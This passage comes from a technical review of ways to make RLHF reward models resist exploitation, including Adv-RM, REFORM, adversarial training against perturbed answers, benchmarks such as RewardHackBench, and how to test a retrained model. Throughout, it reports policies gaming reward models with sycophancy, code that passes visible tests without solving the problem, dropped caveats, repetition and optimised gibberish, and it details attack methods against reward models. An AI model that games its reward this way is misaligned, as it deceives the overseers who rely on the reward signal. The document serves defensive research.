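Each answer that passes becomes the rejected answer in a new pair. The preferred answer is one of the starting model's ordinary answers to the same prompt. It is chosen from those that R₁ scores above the average for that prompt, to avoid the model's poorer answers. The adversarial answer still scores higher than the preferred one, so every new pair contradicts the reward model's current ranking.

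Nobody has to label these pairs if two assumptions hold: that an answer with a high score from one reward model and an extremely low score from another is probably bad, and that a reasonable ordinary answer is better.

Bukharin and colleagues tested the first assumption in a synthetic setting, where a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold score. Disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold score among the starting model's answers (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the adversarial policy's answers. Disagreement therefore predicts quality poorly for ordinary answers and fairly well when it is extreme. They conclude that it is better used to find training data than to penalise uncertain answers while a policy trains, because a penalty would act mostly on ordinary answers and add noise.

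### What the attacks found

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models that were among the best on RewardBench at the time. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the adversarial answer above an ordinary one but the judge preferred the ordinary one. Four people judged 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced them. For comparison, the judges also saw answers from a policy trained for three times as long as was best for its quality, and answers altered by swapping words for synonyms.

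| Target reward model | Adv-RM | Over-trained policy | Synonym swaps | Fault that Adv-RM found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | 20% | Answers that repeat the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | 13% | Nonsense in the middle of a long answer |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | 18% | Answers without punctuation |

The standard errors are 5 or 6 points, except for the 100% result. For one of the targets, the success rate was much lower when language models judged the attacks, perhaps because the attacks also worked on the judges.

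The over-trained policy is the more realistic adversary, because it is trained as any policy is in RLHF, only for longer. People disagreed with the reward model on only about a fifth of the pairs containing that policy's answers. In the synthetic setting, Bukharin and colleagues found that such a policy often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Adv-RM finds much worse answers than ordinary training reaches in that time. This makes it a demanding test of a reward model, but some of the faults it finds might never come up in ordinary training.

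The faults also differed from one reward model to the next. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly, and attacks on either Nemotron model did not transfer to the other. Adversarial pairs made for one reward model are thus unlikely to repair another, and each model needs its own search. However, the lack of transfer from the 340B model to the 70B model follows from the method, because the 70B model served as R₂ in the attack on the 340B model and the adversarial policy was therefore trained to write answers that the 70B model scores badly. The lack of transfer in the other direction is better evidence, because the attack on the 70B model used a different, in-house reward model as R₂.

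### Policies trained on the retrained reward model

Bukharin and colleagues applied the full procedure to reward models with 8 billion parameters and used those to train policies of the same size. They did not retrain the three large reward models.

In the synthetic setting, a policy trained on an ordinary reward model reached its best gold score after about 50 steps. With the adversarially trained reward model, the policy's gold score peaked only slightly higher but barely declined afterwards, and its answers grew little in length.

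They repeated the experiment with human preference data, using two language models and the 70B reward model as judges. The policy stayed better than its starting model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. Training was also more stable than with RRM, which pairs answers with the wrong prompts, although RRM also performed well and developers can use both methods together. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%.

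A longer run with a similar peak is useful mainly because its flatter curve means that stopping too late does less harm. A developer who could measure the gold score at every step would lose little by stopping the ordinary run at its peak. Developers seldom can, since the gold score that matters is human judgement. How the pairs are built may help explain the small gain in peak quality. Every preferred answer comes from the starting model, so the new pairs give the reward model examples of what to avoid, but no examples better than what the starting model can already write.

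### Steering generation with the reward model itself

Adv-RM has to train an adversarial policy with reinforcement learning before it can make any pairs. REFORM, the method in Pathmanathan and Huang's *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (2025), avoids this step by using the reward model to guide an already trained policy's choice of each token (a word or part of a word). It looks for both responses that the reward model scores too high and responses that it scores too low.

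To find good answers that the reward model underrates, they start with a policy aligned with the preference data:

1. The policy proposes its five most likely next tokens.
2. The reward model scores the text so far with each of the five added.
3. The method picks the token with the lowest score, adjusted by a term that keeps the text fluent.
4. The cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

To find bad answers that the reward model overrates, Pathmanathan and Huang use a policy trained on the same data with the labels reversed and pick the token that the reward model scores highest. Reward models learn from complete answers, so scoring unfinished text is an approximation, but Pathmanathan and Huang cite earlier evidence that it works well enough.

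REFORM labels answers by which policy wrote them, treating text from the aligned policy as preferred and text from the misaligned policy as rejected. It therefore needs neither a second reward model nor a human judge.

One of their examples concerns a request for something to put in a person's shampoo as a prank. In the original data, annotators chose an answer suggesting glitter, which scored 3.2, over one suggesting cat litter and crushed vitamins, which scored 0.7. The aligned policy, steered towards low scores, produced a rambling refusal that scored −3.6. Pairing the refusal as preferred with the cat-litter answer as rejected gives a loss of

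log(1 + e^4.3) = 4.3

which is more than ten times the loss of a pair in the right order by one point. The example also shows how uncertain the label can be. A garbled refusal is arguably better than advice that might cause an allergic reaction, but the annotators had preferred a harmless suggestion, and they never saw the refusal.

Pathmanathan and Huang make variants for only the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which are the pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly by the widest margins. They choose these because their earlier research had found that such pairs strongly influence what a reward model learns. By the end of training, these pairs produce almost no gradient, but their variants still produce one because the method keeps a variant only if it reverses the order of the scores. The 5% comes to roughly 2,100 of the 42,537 pairs in Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless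 data and roughly 3,750 of the 75,077 pairs in PKU Beavertails.

REFORM found underrated good answers more effectively than random changes or asking a language model to vary named attributes. It was no better than those simpler methods at finding overrated bad answers, the ones a policy could exploit. When the policy could choose from ten or more tokens instead of five, REFORM found more overrated bad answers, but the text was less readable.

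To test robustness, Pathmanathan and Huang had a language model add padding, capital letters, repetition or misspellings to answers from the test data. On average, these changes reduced the reward model's accuracy less after retraining than before, although the retrained model was slightly more sensitive to capital letters. Accuracy on unchanged answers fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on the Anthropic data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on Beavertails.

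Those figures come from reward models trained from scratch on the old and new pairs together. When Pathmanathan and Huang fine-tuned the existing Beavertails reward model on the new pairs alone, accuracy fell to 51.5%, close to chance. Adding a regularisation term intended to preserve the model's internal representations raised accuracy only to 52.3%. Fine-tuning on a few thousand corrective pairs without ordinary pairs can evidently destroy what a reward model has learned.

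Policies trained on the new reward model wrote slightly less harmful answers, as judged by Google's Gemini, and their text was about as readable as before. This held for best-of-16 sampling, PPO and DPO. But the PPO runs used early stopping, so they do not show whether a policy could train for longer before its quality declined.

Adv-RM always places strange text on the rejected side, whereas REFORM also adds odd-looking answers as preferred ones when their content is right. The preferred examples could teach a reward model not to penalise misspellings and padding, and a policy might then start to produce them. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge this concern but reply that the starting model does not write that way and that the KL penalty keeps the policy close to that model.

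### Training against damaged copies

A simpler way to obtain a reliable label is to damage an answer and require that the damage does not raise its score. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, apply this idea to reward models and to two kinds of search model, retrievers and rerankers, which find and sort relevant passages. For each answer y in a training batch they create a damaged copy y′ and add to the usual loss

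w · max(0, R(x, y′) − R(x, y))²

where w sets the strength. If an irrelevant sentence raises an answer's score from 2.0 to 2.6, the penalty is 0.36w. If it lowers the score, there is no penalty. The comparison is always between an answer and its own copy, so it works on preferred and rejected answers alike and requires no judgement about which of two different answers is better.

Tamber and colleagues tried this penalty with three kinds of damage to the text: simple edits to characters and words, token swaps guided by the reward model's gradients, and inserted sentences on unrelated subjects. A fourth method leaves the text unchanged but slightly shifts its embeddings, the numerical representations of its tokens, in the direction that most increases the loss, then trains the model on both the clean and shifted versions. A fifth trains the model to give paraphrases similar scores, but it added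 so little robustness that they left it out of their combined method.

They then tested each reward model against every kind of attack. In the edit and swap attacks, an automated search could change a rejected answer up to 512 times and succeeded if the changed answer outscored the chosen one. In the insertion test, any rise in a chosen answer's score counted as a success. The table gives success rates for reward models with 3 billion parameters trained at medium strength, with the average number of changes needed in brackets. Failed attacks count as 512 changes.

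| Trained against | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Readable word swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% (98) | 95% (94) | 99% (49) | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67% (256) | 88% (176) | 96% (71) | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 74% (226) | 68% (258) | 97% (76) | 2.04% |
| Shifted embeddings | 89% (148) | 93% (123) | 98% (66) | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85% (163) | 92% (142) | 98% (74) | 0.03% |
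| All four | 63% (276) | 65% (272) | 97% (83) | 0.03% |

Training against one attack also helped protect against similar ones. Training against gradient-guided swaps more than doubled the number of simple edits that an attack needed, and training against simple edits nearly doubled the number of guided swaps needed. Training against edits or swaps gave little protection against inserted sentences, and only training directly against insertions almost eliminated successful attacks of that kind. Shifting the embeddings was also unreliable against insertions, and at two other strengths it raised their success rate to about 4%. Training against insertions gave reward models some protection from edits but made rerankers slightly more vulnerable to them.

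None of the methods gave much protection against readable word swaps, in which a language model proposes replacements that fit the context. These attacks still succeeded at least 96% of the time, although they needed up to 70% more changes. Of the attacks tested, this one produces text most like a policy's own output, so protection was weakest where policy training is most likely to search for exploits. Some of the swaps may be legitimate rewordings that should raise the score slightly, which would make the attack look more successful than it was.

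Tamber and colleagues warn against reading too much into any single attack success rate, because a weaker search makes every model look safer. A retriever trained against simple edits resisted 91% of attacks under a small search budget but only 22% under a large one. Larger models were not reliably more robust. In a family of reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, simple edits succeeded against 86%, 57% and 84% of the answers, respectively.

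The limited carry-over is consistent with *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), in which a reward model was retrained on known exploits and a policy then hacked it, mostly in new ways.

Even so, the combined training improved policies. Tamber and colleagues trained policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters on reward models trained with and without it. At the same KL coefficient, policies that used the adversarially trained reward models had a lower KL divergence per token, and stronger adversarial training lowered it further. Gemini 3 Flash then compared the 8-billion-parameter policies' answers to 1,774 prompts. With the larger of two KL coefficients, it preferred the policy from the reward model with medium-strength adversarial training in 46% of comparisons and the policy from the ordinary reward model in 40%. With the smaller coefficient,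 the figures were 46% and 43%. Both differences were statistically significant.

The policies thus stayed closer to the starting model and produced slightly better answers, as would be expected if the reward model had fewer exploitable errors far from the starting model. Lower KL divergence alone would not show this, because a policy also moves less when the reward model's scores simply vary less. The judge's preference makes this second explanation less likely, but without a gold score measured throughout training, it is unclear how much the adversarial training delayed over-optimisation.

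The high-strength reward model produced policies about as good as the medium-strength one did, even though it predicted ordinary preference pairs slightly less accurately than a reward model without adversarial training. Accuracy on ordinary pairs was therefore a poor guide to how well a reward model would work for policy training.

### When a high-scoring, unusual answer is good

Adv-RM depends most heavily on the assumption that an unusual answer with a high score is a bad one. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) provides an extreme case in which this holds. A leading reward model gave random strings of tokens an average score of −3.4 and reference answers written by GPT-5 an average of 17.5. Gibberish that an attacking model had optimised for the reward model averaged 34 or 44, depending on the version of the attack. Strange text received very high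 scores only after optimisation, and in this experiment all such text was worthless.

Adv-RM would probably miss these exploits, because its adversarial policy writes mostly readable language. That may matter little for ordinary RLHF. Zhang and colleagues trained their attacker without a KL penalty, and a policy that such a penalty keeps near its starting model is unlikely to produce these exploits.

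Among readable answers, a high score combined with an unusual style is weak evidence that an answer is bad. The over-trained policies in Bukharin and colleagues' experiments wrote high-scoring answers that differed from the starting model's, but people sided against the reward model in only 18 to 24% of those pairs. In pairs where the two reward models also disagreed extremely, the figure rose to between 79 and 100%.

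Even then, up to a fifth of the attacks on the 340B model failed to produce a pair in which people preferred the starting model's answer. If the filter lets such pairs into the training data, the reward model learns to reject answers that are as good as the starting model's or better. The most harmful case would be an unusually good answer that R₁ scores highly and R₂ does not, such as a short correct solution to a problem that the starting model usually answers at length and wrongly. Adv-RM would label that answer as rejected, and a policy trained on the new reward model would be rewarded less for writing it.

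### When both reward models share the error

The opposite failure occurs when both reward models overrate an exploit. Suppose flattery raises R₁ to 2.0 and R₂ to 1.8. With λ = 10, the adversarial reward is 2.0 − 18 = −16, so training steers the adversarial policy away from flattery. If the policy still produced a flattering answer, the disagreement filter would discard it. The new dataset would then contain no pairs against flattery, and a later attack of the same kind would miss the exploit too. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

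Two reward models with similar origins are likely to share errors. In the synthetic experiments, R₁ and R₂ learned from the same comparisons and differed only in the random seed that set the order of the data. Any bias in those comparisons, such as annotators' preference for lists, would affect both models. Disagreement between them can reveal errors from chance differences in training, but is much less likely to reveal errors from the data.

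Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, compared Adv-RM with retraining on exploits from a different search, which needs no second reward model. Adv-RM had weaker results on sycophancy and on code written to pass visible tests without solving the problem, which they attribute to shared biases. The other search flags an answer when it scores higher than the preferred answer but its internal representation in the reward model moves in a different direction from the one that separates preferred from rejected answers.

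| Policy training (Llama-3.1-8B) | Sycophancy rate | Code-gaming rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a KL penalty | 67.6% | 56.9% | 79.2 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 43.7% | 70.1 |
| Reward model retrained with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% | 72.8 |
| Reward model retrained on the other search's exploits | 43.1% | 32.3% | 70.4 |

Adv-RM helped with both faults, so shared biases did not make it useless. The other search lowered both rates by about 4 more points but slightly reduced helpfulness. This fits Beigi and colleagues' explanation, but the two searches differ in several respects, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of shared biases.

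People who judged the roughly 1,000 new pairs before training would catch good answers that Adv-RM had labelled as bad, but they would miss exploits that the search had avoided, because those would not be among the pairs. Finding those exploits requires a second reward model trained on different comparisons, or a source of labels that does not depend on reward models.

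## Testing whether the retrained model holds up

A retrained reward model usually ranks its new training pairs correctly, but this is weak evidence that it will correctly score the answers a policy writes next. There are four ways to test it, from weakest to strongest: checking its accuracy on held-out pairs, checking its accuracy on pairs built around known exploits, attacking it again, and training a policy on it and scoring the policy's answers with an independent measure. The weaker tests take little compute and can rule out a bad reward model early, but only the policy run measures over-optimisation directly.

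### Accuracy on held-out pairs

If accuracy on ordinary preference pairs stays level after retraining, the reward model has kept its general ability to rank answers. This is worth checking because fine-tuning on corrective pairs alone cut accuracy almost to chance in one of Pathmanathan and Huang's experiments. But level accuracy is not evidence that the exploits are gone, because ordinary test answers seldom contain them.

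Adv-RM raised the RewardBench score only from 83.29% to 83.99%. A score near 83% on a benchmark of that size has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the change could be due to chance. Bukharin and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose which training checkpoints to keep, which makes it a less independent check. Yet policy training became much more stable with the new reward model. In the clinical counselling experiment of *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, retraining raised accuracy from 78.48% to 78.61%, and the policy then hacked the new reward model. Accuracy barely changed in either case, so it could not have been used to distinguish the two outcomes.

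A retrained reward model can score well on accuracy and still be exploitable, partly because accuracy counts every pair equally, while optimisation favours the answers with the highest scores. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains an exploit that the reward model scores above all other answers. The error hardly affects accuracy, but best-of-1,000 sampling would pick such an answer for about 63% of prompts (1 − 0.999^1000).

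Accuracy also ignores the size of the score gaps. A reward model that scores every good answer 0.01 above every bad one has perfect accuracy but gives a policy very little to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues that accuracy alone may not show how useful a reward model is for training. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) summarise that paper as finding that the variance of the scores matters too.

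### How well benchmarks predict policy quality

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) defines the "proxy gap" as the difference between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. It reports that its own test of personalised preferences tracks policy quality better than other benchmarks. Three other studies measured the size of the gap.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models, each with a different share of its training labels flipped. Each model in turn provided the gold score while the other nine served as proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they divided the gold-score gain from optimising the proxy by the gain from optimising the gold model itself. Accuracy on RewardBench answers correlated with this ratio at 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.64 for PPO, where it accounts for about 41% of the variation.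 The reward models differed only in random label noise, so the study does not show how well accuracy detects the systematic biases that retraining is meant to remove.

They also found that the choice of test pairs matters. For PPO, accuracy was a better predictor when the preferred answers were among the best by gold score and the rejected ones were middling. For best-of-n sampling, which optimises less strongly, the most useful pairs combined a middling answer with a poor one. A test set for a reward model that will train a policy should therefore include excellent answers paired with middling ones.

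RewardBench 2 is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In most areas the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each prompt from seven existing benchmarks. The models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose.

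The relationship was much weaker for policy training. The same policy was trained with PPO using 17 reward models, and its results were averaged over nine benchmarks. The policy's average before training was 54.1.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own model family, trained on similar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three made deliberately poor by flipping labels | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
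| Five from another model family or trained on other prompts | 65.6–72.9 | 54.5–58.5 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score in these runs also performed best in best-of-16 sampling, but a policy trained on it reached only 54.5. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the reward model and the policy having different base models. Retraining usually keeps the base model, so the nine matched reward models are more relevant here. Among them, a rise from 50 to 68 on RewardBench 2 predicted no improvement in the policy. The results also come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they show peak quality but not how far it fell afterwards.

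*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before choosing between two answers. Two models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B (unrelated to the RRM method described earlier), scored less than one point apart on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily when each was used to train a policy, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

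A reward model can choose the right answer for a wrong reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it used bullet points. On one benchmark, this applied to 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Across the reward models tested, plain accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with policy quality, compared with 0.92 to 0.96 for a score that also required sound reasoning.

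The second set of figures is probably too optimistic. It covers only a handful of reward models, four of which Lai and colleagues trained themselves, and Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference explanations and checked the reasoning against them. The method also does not apply to reward models that output only a score, with no reasoning to check. For those, the closest equivalent is to test pairs in which superficial features favour one response and quality favours the other.

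### Accuracy on pairs built around known exploits

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 such pairs covering 13 kinds of exploit. For 784 of them, two attorneys prepared questions and sound answers on law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to add one fault while keeping its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the pairs. The faulty answers were on average 1% longer than the sound ones, so a reward model could not do well or badly on these pairs through length alone. The other 419 are general-purpose pairs from RewardBench.

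Eight reward models preferred the sound answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of the 967 test pairs. Their results on individual exploits varied much more.

| Reward model | Size (parameters) | Average | Lowest result on one exploit | Type of exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6B | 67.5% | 33.9% | Fake or unsupported authority |
| InternLM2-reward | 1.8B | 70.0% | 45.7% | Off-topic answer |
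| RM-Mistral | 7B | 71.0% | 43.5% | Polished style hiding errors |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 8B | 71.8% | 40.0% | Removed caveats |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 74.2% | 21.4% | Removed caveats |
| InternLM2-reward | 20B | 79.9% | 61.4% | Broken reasoning |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 82.8% | 65.7% | Fake or unsupported authority |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 8B | 84.1% | 60.9% | Fake or unsupported authority |

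GRM-Llama-3.2 got every pair right in one of the reasoning categories, but when the other answer lacked appropriate caveats, it scored the sound answer higher in only 15 of 70 pairs (21%, where chance is 50%). Training a policy on it would strongly reward dropping caveats. Evaluations should therefore report results separately for each exploit, because the average hides the one a policy is most likely to use.

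A pass on these pairs shows that the reward model no longer overrates the tested exploit in the tested form, but not that the correction extends to other exploits. Liu, Bo and colleagues fine-tuned all eight reward models on a mixture with one benchmark pair for every five ordinary pairs. The rate at which the models preferred the sound answer rose by an average of 7 points on each model's three or four worst professional exploits, but by only 2 points on the rest. The rest included all the general-purpose exploits, which had no pairs in the training data.

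Developers can measure whether retraining carries over to exploits it did not cover by keeping some exploit types out of the retraining data. Holding out individual pairs is not enough, because the reward model may still detect patterns typical of the rewriting model.

### A fresh attack

A new search for exploits tests the retrained reward model on answers that nobody chose in advance. The search should run on the old and new reward models with the same prompts and budget. If the success rate is much lower on the new model, that search no longer finds exploits easily.

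The result depends on how hard the test searches for attacks, as Tamber and colleagues warned, and on what counts as success. Bukharin and colleagues used two rules in their synthetic experiments. Under the looser rule, an attack succeeds if the reward model and the gold model rank two answers in opposite orders. Under the stricter rule, the attack must score above average on the reward model and more than 1.96 standard deviations below average on the gold model. Synonym swaps succeeded on 18.8% of the test prompts under the looser rule and on none under the stricter one, whereas Adv-RM succeeded on all of them under both. The looser rule makes weak attacks look more dangerous than they are, because the two models can easily rank answers of similar quality differently by chance.

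Repeating only the search that produced the training pairs is also too lenient a test, since the reward model may have learned to detect that attacker's style. A second search should differ in some important way, for example by starting from a different policy or using a comparison reward model trained on other data. Even if both searches fail, the reward model may have exploits that neither could find.

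### A full policy run

A policy run measures directly whether the gold score keeps rising. Best-of-n sampling is a cheaper alternative, but best-of-16 reaches a KL divergence of only 1.8 nats, which may be too little to reach the exploits. A useful comparison goes like this:

1. Choose the gold score before training. If it is a larger reward model, the difference in size imitates human preferences too complex for the proxy to capture fully, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains. Whatever the choice, it should not come from the model that made or filtered the new pairs.
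2. Train one policy on the old reward model and one on the new, with the same starting model, prompts and settings. Continue well past the old run's peak.
3. At regular intervals, have each policy answer the same held-out prompts. Record the reward-model score, the gold score and the KL divergence.
4. Plot the gold score against the reward-model score for each run. Note the peak gold score, the step and KL divergence at which it occurs, and the final gold score.
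5. Repeat the runs with different random seeds if the budget allows.

The table shows how to read the results, using invented numbers.

| Step | Old: KL | Old: reward score | Old: gold score | New: KL | New: reward score | New: gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 4 | 1.1 | 5.8 | 3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| 200 | 9 | 1.9 | 6.2 | 7 | 1.4 | 6.2 |
| 300 | 16 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 12 | 1.9 | 6.4 |
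| 400 | 25 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 18 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| 500 | 36 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 25 | 2.6 | 6.1 |

With the old reward model, the gold score peaks at 6.2 at step 200 (KL divergence 9 nats) and ends at 4.7, below where it started. With the new one, it peaks at 6.4 at step 300 (KL divergence 12 nats) and ends at 6.1. Retraining raised the peak by 0.2 and cut the drop after it from 1.5 to 0.3. The two columns of reward scores are not comparable because each reward model has its own scale.

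The new policy also moved more slowly, which could by itself delay the decline. Comparing the runs at the same KL divergence helps separate the two explanations. At 25 nats, the gold score is 5.3 with the old reward model and 6.1 with the new one, so slower movement does not explain the whole improvement.

If the gold scores of single answers have a standard deviation of 2 and each average covers 500 prompts, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.13. Sampling error could then explain the higher peak, but the advantage of 1.4 at the end is too large for that. A measured peak is also biased upwards, because it is the highest of several noisy measurements.

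*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* reports scores on MindEval, an external benchmark, for the original clinical run, before any retraining. The policy peaked at 3.69, averaged 3.39 over the last quarter of training (steps 150 to 200) and ended at 3.37, while the reward-model score kept rising. The average shows that the low final score was not just one bad checkpoint.

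Checkpoints need to start early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) found that accuracy was already falling within the first tenth of a policy's training run on legal reasoning.

| Step (of 476) | KL divergence (approximate) | Proxy reward | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

These accuracies come from only 84 questions, so each has a standard error of about 5 points. On 320 questions compared before and after training, 141 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right, which confirmed the decline. The KL divergence was tiny throughout, which shows that a limit chosen for one task can be far too loose for another.

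The average gold score can also hide errors among the highest-scoring answers, which influence training the most. Wolf and colleagues therefore put the proxy and gold rewards on a common scale and compared their whole distributions, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. They did this every 300 steps on 2,000 unseen instructions. A simpler check is to record the average gold score of the 10% of answers that the reward model rates highest.

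A good result shows that the reward model held up for one policy, one training method, one set of prompts and a certain number of steps. It does not rule out a decline under longer or stronger training, or with a policy that can find subtler exploits. The result also depends on the gold score being right.

### Checking the judge

Bukharin and colleagues had people and two language models judge the Adv-RM attacks. For one reward model, the share of attacks counted as successful differed widely between judges, as the table shows.

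| Target reward model | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

A developer who used only Llama 405B as judge would have concluded that the Llama-3.1-Nemotron reward model was fairly robust. The same judge nearly matched human verdicts on the other two reward models, so its general reliability did not predict how it would handle a particular exploit, in this case nonsense in the middle of a long answer. The judge and the target reward model both belong to the Llama family and may share a blind spot, though Bukharin and colleagues did not test that explanation.

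Part of the difference may come from the scoring rule. The language models judged each pair in both orders, and an attack counted as successful only if they preferred the ordinary answer both times. An inconsistent judge would therefore lower the success rate, just as a judge fooled by the attack would.

DeepSeek-R1's judgements were closer to people's on these attacks but not on subtler ones. For the Skywork model, it counted 56% of the synonym-swap attacks as successful, compared with 20% for people and 2% for Llama 405B. Averaging the two language models would give 29%, which is closer to the human figure, but only because DeepSeek-R1 overcounted and Llama 405B undercounted here.

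Judges should come from different model families than the policy, the reward model and the model that wrote the new pairs. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour answers from their own base model's family, and earlier research found a similar preference in language-model judges. People should also label a sample of the pairs for each exploit, so that developers can see where a judge goes wrong. With 50 pairs, the standard error is at most 7 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a gap like the one between 83% and 24%.

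Using several judges can also show whether a decline is real. In the clinical run, GLM 5.2 supplied the main MindEval scores, and Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored the same policy again. The drop from the peak to the average over the last quarter of the run was 0.30 with GLM 5.2, 0.26 with Kimi-K3 and 0.50 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Because scores fell with all three, the decline was not an artefact of a single judge.

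Judges that read one answer at a time can still miss repetition. In a creative-writing run from the same paper, almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt. Any one of these stories might be good, so the problem appears only when someone compares many of them. Counting common words, openings and endings across a few hundred answers from each checkpoint would reveal such a pattern, and the next search for exploits could start there.

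## What one round of retraining costs

A round of retraining involves finding exploits, making and checking preference pairs, retraining the reward model, running a policy on it and testing the result. Most of this work has to be repeated in each round, because retraining changes which answers the reward model scores too highly.

| Part | Needed again in every round | Carried over |
|---|---|---|
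| Finding exploits | A search against the current reward model | Search code and prompts |
| Making and checking pairs | New answers and labels | All earlier pairs |
| Retraining | A training run, from scratch or from the previous version | The original comparisons |
| Running a policy | A run on the last reward model, plus one on each earlier version that developers want to test | The starting model |
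| Testing | A fresh attack, gold scores for new checkpoints and a sample of human labels | Held-out pairs and the choice of gold score |

### Compute for 8-billion-parameter models

Bukharin and colleagues give the time and hardware for each training stage of Adv-RM, using Nvidia A100 processors and models with 8 billion parameters:

- A reward model takes 4 hours on 8 processors, or 32 A100-hours.
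- A policy run takes 12 hours on 16 processors, or 192 A100-hours.
- An adversarial policy also takes 12 hours on 16 processors, or 192 A100-hours.

Ordinary RLHF needs one reward model and one policy run, which makes 224 A100-hours. Each round of Adv-RM adds an adversarial policy and a new reward model, which also come to 224. Two rounds bring the total to 672, the figure that Bukharin and colleagues report. By the same arithmetic, n rounds would take

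224 × (n + 1) A100-hours

so three rounds would take 896. This formula is an extrapolation rather than a published result, and it assumes that every search takes as long as the first.

The total appears to leave out the second reward model, R₂, whose disagreement with the target guides the search. Training it once would add 32 A100-hours, and training a new one for each of the two searches would add 64. A developer who already has a suitable second model needs only the compute to run it.

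The 672 hours also include only one ordinary policy run, on the final reward model. To see what each round achieved, a developer would need a separate policy run on the original reward model and on each of the two retrained ones. Training three reward models (96 hours) and two adversarial policies (384), plus three ordinary policy runs (576), would take 1,056 A100-hours. Tuning could add to this. Bukharin and colleagues chose λ from three values and the reward model's learning rate from four, but their total counts one run of each model. Trying every value in every round would raise the compute for each round from 224 to 704 A100-hours.

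They give no figures for retraining larger reward models. The adversarial policy had 8 billion parameters even when its target had 340 billion, so the policy need not grow with the target. Scoring the policy's answers and retraining the target would both take more compute if the target were larger.

Other searches need much less training. He and colleagues trained their explainer, which describes why one answer outscored another, in about 3.5 hours on a single A100 at either 4 or 8 billion parameters. That is less than a fiftieth of the compute for an adversarial policy, but other language models do much of the work. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions for 4,825 training examples. For the second training stage, He and colleagues sampled the explainer four times on each of 4,000 answer pairs, and GPT-5.4-mini rewrote two answers to test each candidate description. If each sample gave one usable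 candidate, that would take 32,000 rewrites. They do not report what these calls cost. They also ran only one round, so it is unclear whether the explainer would need retraining after the reward model changed.

In the clinical counselling experiment in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, the developers found exploits while training the policy, so they didn't need a separate adversarial policy to search for them. Every five steps, a language model reviewed 32 of the policy's answers and could add one behaviour to a list of penalties. A smaller model checked every answer against the list. Over 200 steps, that comes to 40 reviews and about 102,000 checked answers. The paper names the type of processor but doesn't report GPU-hours.

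Testing adds to the cost. The clinical test used 50 simulated conversations of 10 turns per checkpoint, so testing 20 checkpoints, for example, would take 1,000 conversations, each of which needs a simulated patient and a judge. The benchmark normally uses two Claude models for these roles, but the experiment used GLM 5.2 for both to reduce the cost.

### How many pairs a round needs

| Experiment | New pairs | Other pairs in the training set | How the new pairs get their labels |
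|---|---|---|---|
| Bukharin and colleagues | About 1,000 per round | The whole original dataset | Extreme disagreement between two reward models |
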